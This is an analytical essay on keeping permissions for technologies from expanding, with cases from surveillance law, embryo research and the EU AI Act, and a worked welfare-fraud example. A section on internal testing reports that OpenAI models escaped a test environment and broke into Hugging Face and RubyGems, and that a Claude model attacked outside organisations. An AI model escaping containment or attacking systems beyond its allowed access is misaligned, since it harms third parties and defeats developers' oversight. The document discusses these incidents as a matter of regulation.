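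Germany has kept one such limit for about twenty years. Since 2005 it has electronically recorded lorries on its motorways to charge tolls. The toll law bars anyone from using or seizing the data for other purposes, including criminal investigations. Police and politicians have pressed for an exception since a 2005 killing in which the suspect was a lorry driver, but parliament has kept the ban.

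Singapore relied instead on a minister's promise in June 2020 that the government would use data from TraceTogether, its Covid-19 contact-tracing programme, only for contact tracing. By January 2021 nearly 80% of residents had joined. Another minister then told parliament that police could obtain the data under the ordinary code of criminal procedure, and it emerged that they had already done so in a murder case. After an outcry, parliament restricted police access to seven categories of serious crime.

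The German law explicitly overrode the general powers of police to collect evidence, whereas the Singaporean promise left those powers in place.

### Case-by-case licensing

Licensing requires a new decision for each use. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority approves mitochondrial donation patient by patient. It also decides which inherited conditions clinics may test embryos for, and it requires that the condition be serious and the risk significant. In 2006 it agreed in principle to tests for inherited cancers that usually appear in adulthood and that some carriers never develop. The list of approved conditions has since grown to more than 600.

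Licensing evidently did not stop gradual expansion, but it made each step visible. Parliament's outright bans remain in place. For example, clinics still may not choose an embryo's sex for social reasons.

But a licence binds only the licensed clinic. In December 2025 *The Guardian* reported that some patients were asking British clinics for their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company, which ranked the embryos by predicted IQ, among other things.

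### Expiry dates and renewal votes

An expiry date shifts the burden to a power's supporters, who have to win a new vote to keep it. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a good test. It lets intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. These include messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and has since faced four main decisions on renewal, not counting short extensions.

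| Year | Decision | Effect on the power |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Renewed for five years | No change |
| 2018 | Renewed for six years | Slightly narrower: the FBI needed a court order to read the results of some searches in ordinary criminal cases |
| 2024 | Renewed for two years | Mixed: stricter rules for FBI searches, but more kinds of company had to comply |
| 2026 | Not renewed; lapsed on 12 June | Collection continued |

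In four decisions on renewal, Congress refused once and added some restrictions twice. A much larger restriction, which would have required warrants for searches about Americans, failed in the House of Representatives in 2024 on a 212–212 tie.

The 2026 lapse followed failed votes in both chambers. In the Senate, seven Republicans joined Democrats in blocking an extension, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Some of the Republicans wanted changes to the law. But Congress was also fighting over who should lead the intelligence agencies (DiMolfetta, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, 2026), so the votes did not reflect views on surveillance alone.

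The lapse did not stop the surveillance either. A court approves the programme a year at a time, and collection can continue until the current approval runs out, even if the law expires first, according to McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). The court had last approved the programme in March. By mid-November Congress had still not decided whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

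Agencies also come to depend on a power before it expires. McDaniel reports that, by the government's account, over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on Section 702. Such reliance gives agencies a strong argument for renewal when legislators are nervous.

The Patriot Act, passed after September 11, had a similar history. Congress gave 16 of its surveillance provisions expiry dates and in 2006 made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two was Section 215, which the government secretly used to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress renewed it several times, and many members did not know about the phone records when they voted. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. At the next deadline, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection, and in 2020 it let Section 215 lapse.

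Expiry dates thus seem to work better when legislators learn before they vote how the operator has used the power. An expiry date also needs to shut the system down, not only end the authority to start something new.

### Public registers and audits

A public register lists the systems an organisation uses and their purposes. In February 2024 the British government made its algorithm register compulsory for central departments. That November *The Guardian* found that no department had added an entry since the change. The register had 33 entries by January 2025, according to a parliamentary committee. Outsiders cannot tell from a short register whether departments use few algorithms or leave many unreported.

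Audits of a system's logs can reveal uses that nobody declared. Under Section 702, for example, the FBI records its searches and Justice Department lawyers check samples of them. A court opinion released in 2023 disclosed more than 278,000 improper searches, including some about people arrested at protests after the murder of George Floyd.

In 2021, as such problems came to light, the FBI changed its software so that agents had to opt in to searching this data. Its searches about Americans fell from around 3 million in the year ending November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year. Nearly 2 million of the earlier searches came from one batch related to a cyberattack, but even without that batch the number fell by almost 90%.

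Auditors need protection from the people they audit. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed three members of the independent board that oversees counter-terrorism surveillance, leaving it with too few members to issue formal reports.

### Technical limits

Some systems cannot serve a new purpose until someone rebuilds them, but Luca, a popular pandemic app in Germany, needed no rebuilding. It stored details of people's visits to restaurants and other places so that health offices could trace infections, and the law barred other uses of the data. But in late 2021, after a man fell to his death outside a restaurant in Mainz, police persuaded a health office to request the guests' details from Luca as though there had been an infection. The police obtained data on 21 people, and prosecutors later apologised.

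Germany's official contact-tracing app, Corona-Warn-App, used a design by Apple and Google in which phones exchanged random codes and each phone checked for infected contacts itself. No central list of contacts existed for the police to request, so limiting the app to contact tracing did not depend on officials obeying the law.

But epidemiologists could not study the list either. A technical limit blocks good later uses along with bad ones, so it suits cases where officials fear misuse more than they value flexibility.

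### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Britain's 14-day rule is the best-known attempt to set a lasting limit on a sympathetic use of a contested technology. In 1984 a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended letting scientists study human embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point the primitive streak appears, the first sign of the body's future layout, and the embryo can usually no longer split into twins. People who disagreed about the moral importance of embryos could still agree on whether a study had kept to the limit.

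In 1985 the House of Commons gave preliminary approval to a ban on embryo research by 238 votes to 66, but the bill ran out of time. Five years later the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow the research, and the 14-day limit became law. The limit probably helped win over doubters, much as the promise not to attempt germline changes helped somatic gene therapy.

The 14-day limit is still in force after 36 years, but this is weaker evidence against the slippery slope than it seems, because the limit has been tested for only about ten of those years. *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (Greely, 2022) points out that for most of the limit's history nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than about seven days. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule.

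Parliament kept the 14-day limit but widened the range of embryo research it permitted. The 1990 law allowed research mainly on infertility, miscarriage, contraception and inherited disease. In 2001 parliament added serious disease in general, which allowed work on embryonic stem cells, and in 2008 it permitted some embryos that combine human and animal material.

The 14-day limit on embryo research may now change as well. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended extending it to a maximum of 30 days. The council thinks research on later embryos could, for example, improve IVF and reduce miscarriages. Scientists would have to justify a specific time limit for each project beyond 14 days, and the regulator would enforce it as a condition of the licence. Parliament would have to change the law first.

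This is some evidence that people defend a limit until it becomes inconvenient. But scientists have obeyed this one for ten years even though breaking it might have made their careers, and the proposal to change it has come through a public review. It probably helped that the limit is a number an inspector can check, that few laboratories do the work, and that breaking the rule is a crime.

Even a clear rule can fail to cover close substitutes for what it restricts. Researchers can now grow embryo-like structures from stem cells without fertilising an egg, and Greely treats the limits on these "model embryos" as a separate question, not covered by the 14-day rule.

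### Overseeing uses and overseeing capabilities

The six tools work best when an operator needs permission for each use. A general-purpose AI model makes this harder, because a company could show regulators an excellent hospital assistant built on a model that can also find ways into a bank's network. If regulators look only at the assistant, they may correctly approve it without learning that the model can hack.

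Under capability-based oversight, evaluators test what the underlying model can do. They might ask it to break into practice networks, for instance, and require stronger safeguards if it succeeds. The result would be the same whether the developer planned to launch the model in hospitals or casinos, so choosing a sympathetic first use would not satisfy the requirements.

But capability tests reveal little about harm from weak systems. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used software called MiDAS to detect unemployment insurance fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the software had decided without human involvement and found no fraud in 93% of them. A hacking test would have found no danger in MiDAS, which harmed people because officials gave it power over benefits without checking its decisions.

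Regulators therefore need both kinds of oversight, which the EU's AI Act combines. Most of the Act regulates AI by use, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and emergency triage. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that legislators have postponed those duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Separate duties for general-purpose models apply regardless of a model's first use.

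### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models must document how the models work, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, report serious incidents and test the models, including by attacking them as an adversary would.

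The Act uses computing power as a rough measure of capability. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, regulators presume that a model is general-purpose above 10²³ operations of training and that it poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. A common approximation for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the higher threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ and be over it.

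Like the 14-day limit, this threshold is a number that an inspector can check. But embryos develop at much the same rate every year, whereas AI developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power. A threshold that covered only the most capable models in 2024 will gradually miss dangerous ones unless regulators revise it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which helps if it notices the model in time.

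These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order providers to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

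The Commission needs staff to use its broad powers, but its model-evaluation unit had only 36 when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission also depends partly on companies to report their own incidents. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models escaped testing in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

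### The dispute over internal testing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission has asked both companies for information and is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January.

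It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it has two exemptions for research. One is for AI that a company builds and uses only for "scientific research and development". The other is for research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the exemptions leave much of a company's internal use of AI within the law. His argument has several steps:

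- A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU, so it need not sell anything.
- If the company builds its general-purpose model into such a system, the Act treats the model as being on the market.
- The exemption for scientific research requires research to be the "sole purpose", which excludes a model that also helps to develop products.

Pistillo draws the distinction between scientific and product research from the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Improving a factory's production process counts as product research. By analogy, a small laboratory experiment on AI might be exempt, while a model that helps thousands of employees build the company's next product would not be.

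In *Are you a GPAI model provider*, the law firm Weil reads the Act more narrowly. It advises that the Act generally does not cover models used only internally, unless they are essential to a product or service or affect individuals' rights.

Even Pistillo's reading exempts testing before a company deploys a model internally, so the outcome may depend on what else each company was doing with the model. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI found an "internal-only research model" played the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI used that model only in research, it has a plausible claim to an exemption. If it used the model only in the United States, the words "own use in the Union" create another difficulty for the Commission.

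The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models have duties "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. That argument seems strong for a model the provider eventually sells, but weaker for one it never releases.

The second exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". An agent that breaks into a real company has clearly left the laboratory, but this wording may not help the Commission much. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the phrase refers to temporary trials with human participants and official approval, and an accidental break-in does not fit that description well.

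If internal testing is exempt, the EU's oversight of capabilities may start only when a developer has a product to show. The developer would again have some control over what regulators see first, and an accident before then would fall under other laws, such as those on hacking.

### Objections to stricter rules

Suspicion of benign uses can delay benefits. For a decade, embryo researchers have had to stop their experiments at day 14, and some of what they might have learned about miscarriage could have helped patients by now. If hospitals couldn't use any AI system until regulators had considered all its possible misuses, some patients would die in the meantime.

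This is a good argument against delaying the first use, but most of the tools above do not require a delay. Germany could start charging tolls at once because the limit applied only to other uses of the data. The drawback comes later, when someone who proposes a valuable second use has to get a new decision. Regulators can shorten the wait by setting a deadline for their answer. Technical limits are a greater obstacle because they can rule out the second use altogether.

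Another objection is that a permission may widen because people have learned something and changed their minds. The Nuffield Council based its proposal partly on a public dialogue, whose participants wanted a clear legal limit, research that benefits the public and strong oversight. If parliament debates the evidence and agrees to a 30-day limit, it would be odd to call that function creep.

Widening a permission is not always a failure. A fair test is whether the people deciding knew what they were approving and had a real chance to refuse. A parliamentary vote on the 30-day limit would meet that test. The early renewals of Section 215 did not, because many legislators lacked the most important fact.

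Capability rules can also burden harmless users. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish code and models alongside their papers may be liable under the Act. Safeguards can block legitimate work because a security researcher and a criminal may ask a model the same question.

The EU's thresholds spare most small users from the heaviest duties. According to CMS, only a substantial modification makes someone the provider of a modified model. A modification usually counts as substantial if it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A hospital that trained a 100-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens of medical text would use about 6 × 10²⁰, less than one five-thousandth of that threshold. Blocked requests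 are harder to fix, because developers can verify security researchers and give them wider access, but this favours people at well-known organisations.

### A triage system for benefit fraud

Suppose an EU country has approved an AI system for hospital triage. The system uses symptoms, test results and medical notes to rank patients by how urgently they need care. The country's welfare agency now wants to use it to flag disability claims that may be fraudulent. The agency argues that the system can interpret medical records and has worked safely for two years.

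Some of the evidence from the hospitals is still useful.

| Evidence from triage | Does it carry over? | What the agency still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the underlying model's dangerous capabilities | Yes, if the model and its access to tools are unchanged | New tests after any significant change |
| Security and reliability | Mostly | Checks of connections to the agency's computers |
| Ability to read medical notes | Partly | Tests on claim forms and old records |
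| Accuracy in ranking urgency | No | Accuracy in detecting fraud |
| Error rates for different groups | No | New rates by disability, age and nationality, among others |
| Nurses' success in catching mistakes | No | A trial of whether caseworkers overrule bad flags |
| Permission to use patients' records | No | A new legal basis |

Accuracy would matter differently from one use to another even if the error rates were identical. Suppose the system flags 95% of the cases it should and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 10,000 emergency patients, 2,000 of whom need urgent care, it would correctly flag 1,900 and wrongly flag 800. About 70% of the flags would be right, and a wrong flag would usually mean that a nurse saw someone sooner than necessary.

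If 1% of 10,000 disability claims were fraudulent, the system would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 990, so only about 9% of its flags would be right. A wrong flag could cost an honest claimant months of income, especially if the agency stopped payments while it investigated. For half the flags to be right, the system could wrongly flag only about 1% of honest claims.

The agency would also struggle to measure these rates from its existing files. Hospitals soon find out whether a patient was seriously ill, but the agency knows about fraud mainly in the claims it chose to investigate. A system trained on those files might therefore learn which claims investigators tend to choose. In 2024 a British campaign group obtained an official review of a model used to detect fraud in advance welfare payments, which had found that the model singled people out unevenly by age, disability and nationality,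 among other characteristics. To measure the rates properly, the agency would need to investigate a random sample of claims, including ones the system did not flag.

Using hospital records for fraud detection could also harm the original use, because patients might tell triage nurses less if they feared losing their benefits. In 2018 the British government largely stopped giving immigration officials patients' addresses from health service records after doctors and members of parliament warned that the sharing deterred people from seeking care.

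Pew found that most Americans want AI to help search for benefit fraud, but public support would not be enough to decide the request, because it isn't evidence that this system can do the job. The triage approval would not be enough under the AI Act either. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, changing the purpose for which a system was assessed will normally require a new assessment, even though emergency triage and decisions about public benefits are both on the high-risk list.

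The hospital regulator knows too little about welfare to decide whether to allow this new use, and the agency and the developer both have an interest in approving it. Parliament should decide whether the agency may use medical records to look for fraud, because that changes the terms on which patients provided their information. If parliament agrees, an independent regulator should decide whether the system is accurate and fair enough, with advice from the data protection authority and from disabled people who claim benefits.

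If the only evidence comes from triage, the regulator should refuse full use but could allow a one-year trial. The trial would use records that claimants submitted with their claims, not hospital files. Caseworkers would investigate flagged claims and a random sample of the rest without knowing which were which, and nobody would lose a payment because of a flag. The regulator would publish the error rates, and the system would switch off at the end of the year unless the regulator approved a new application.
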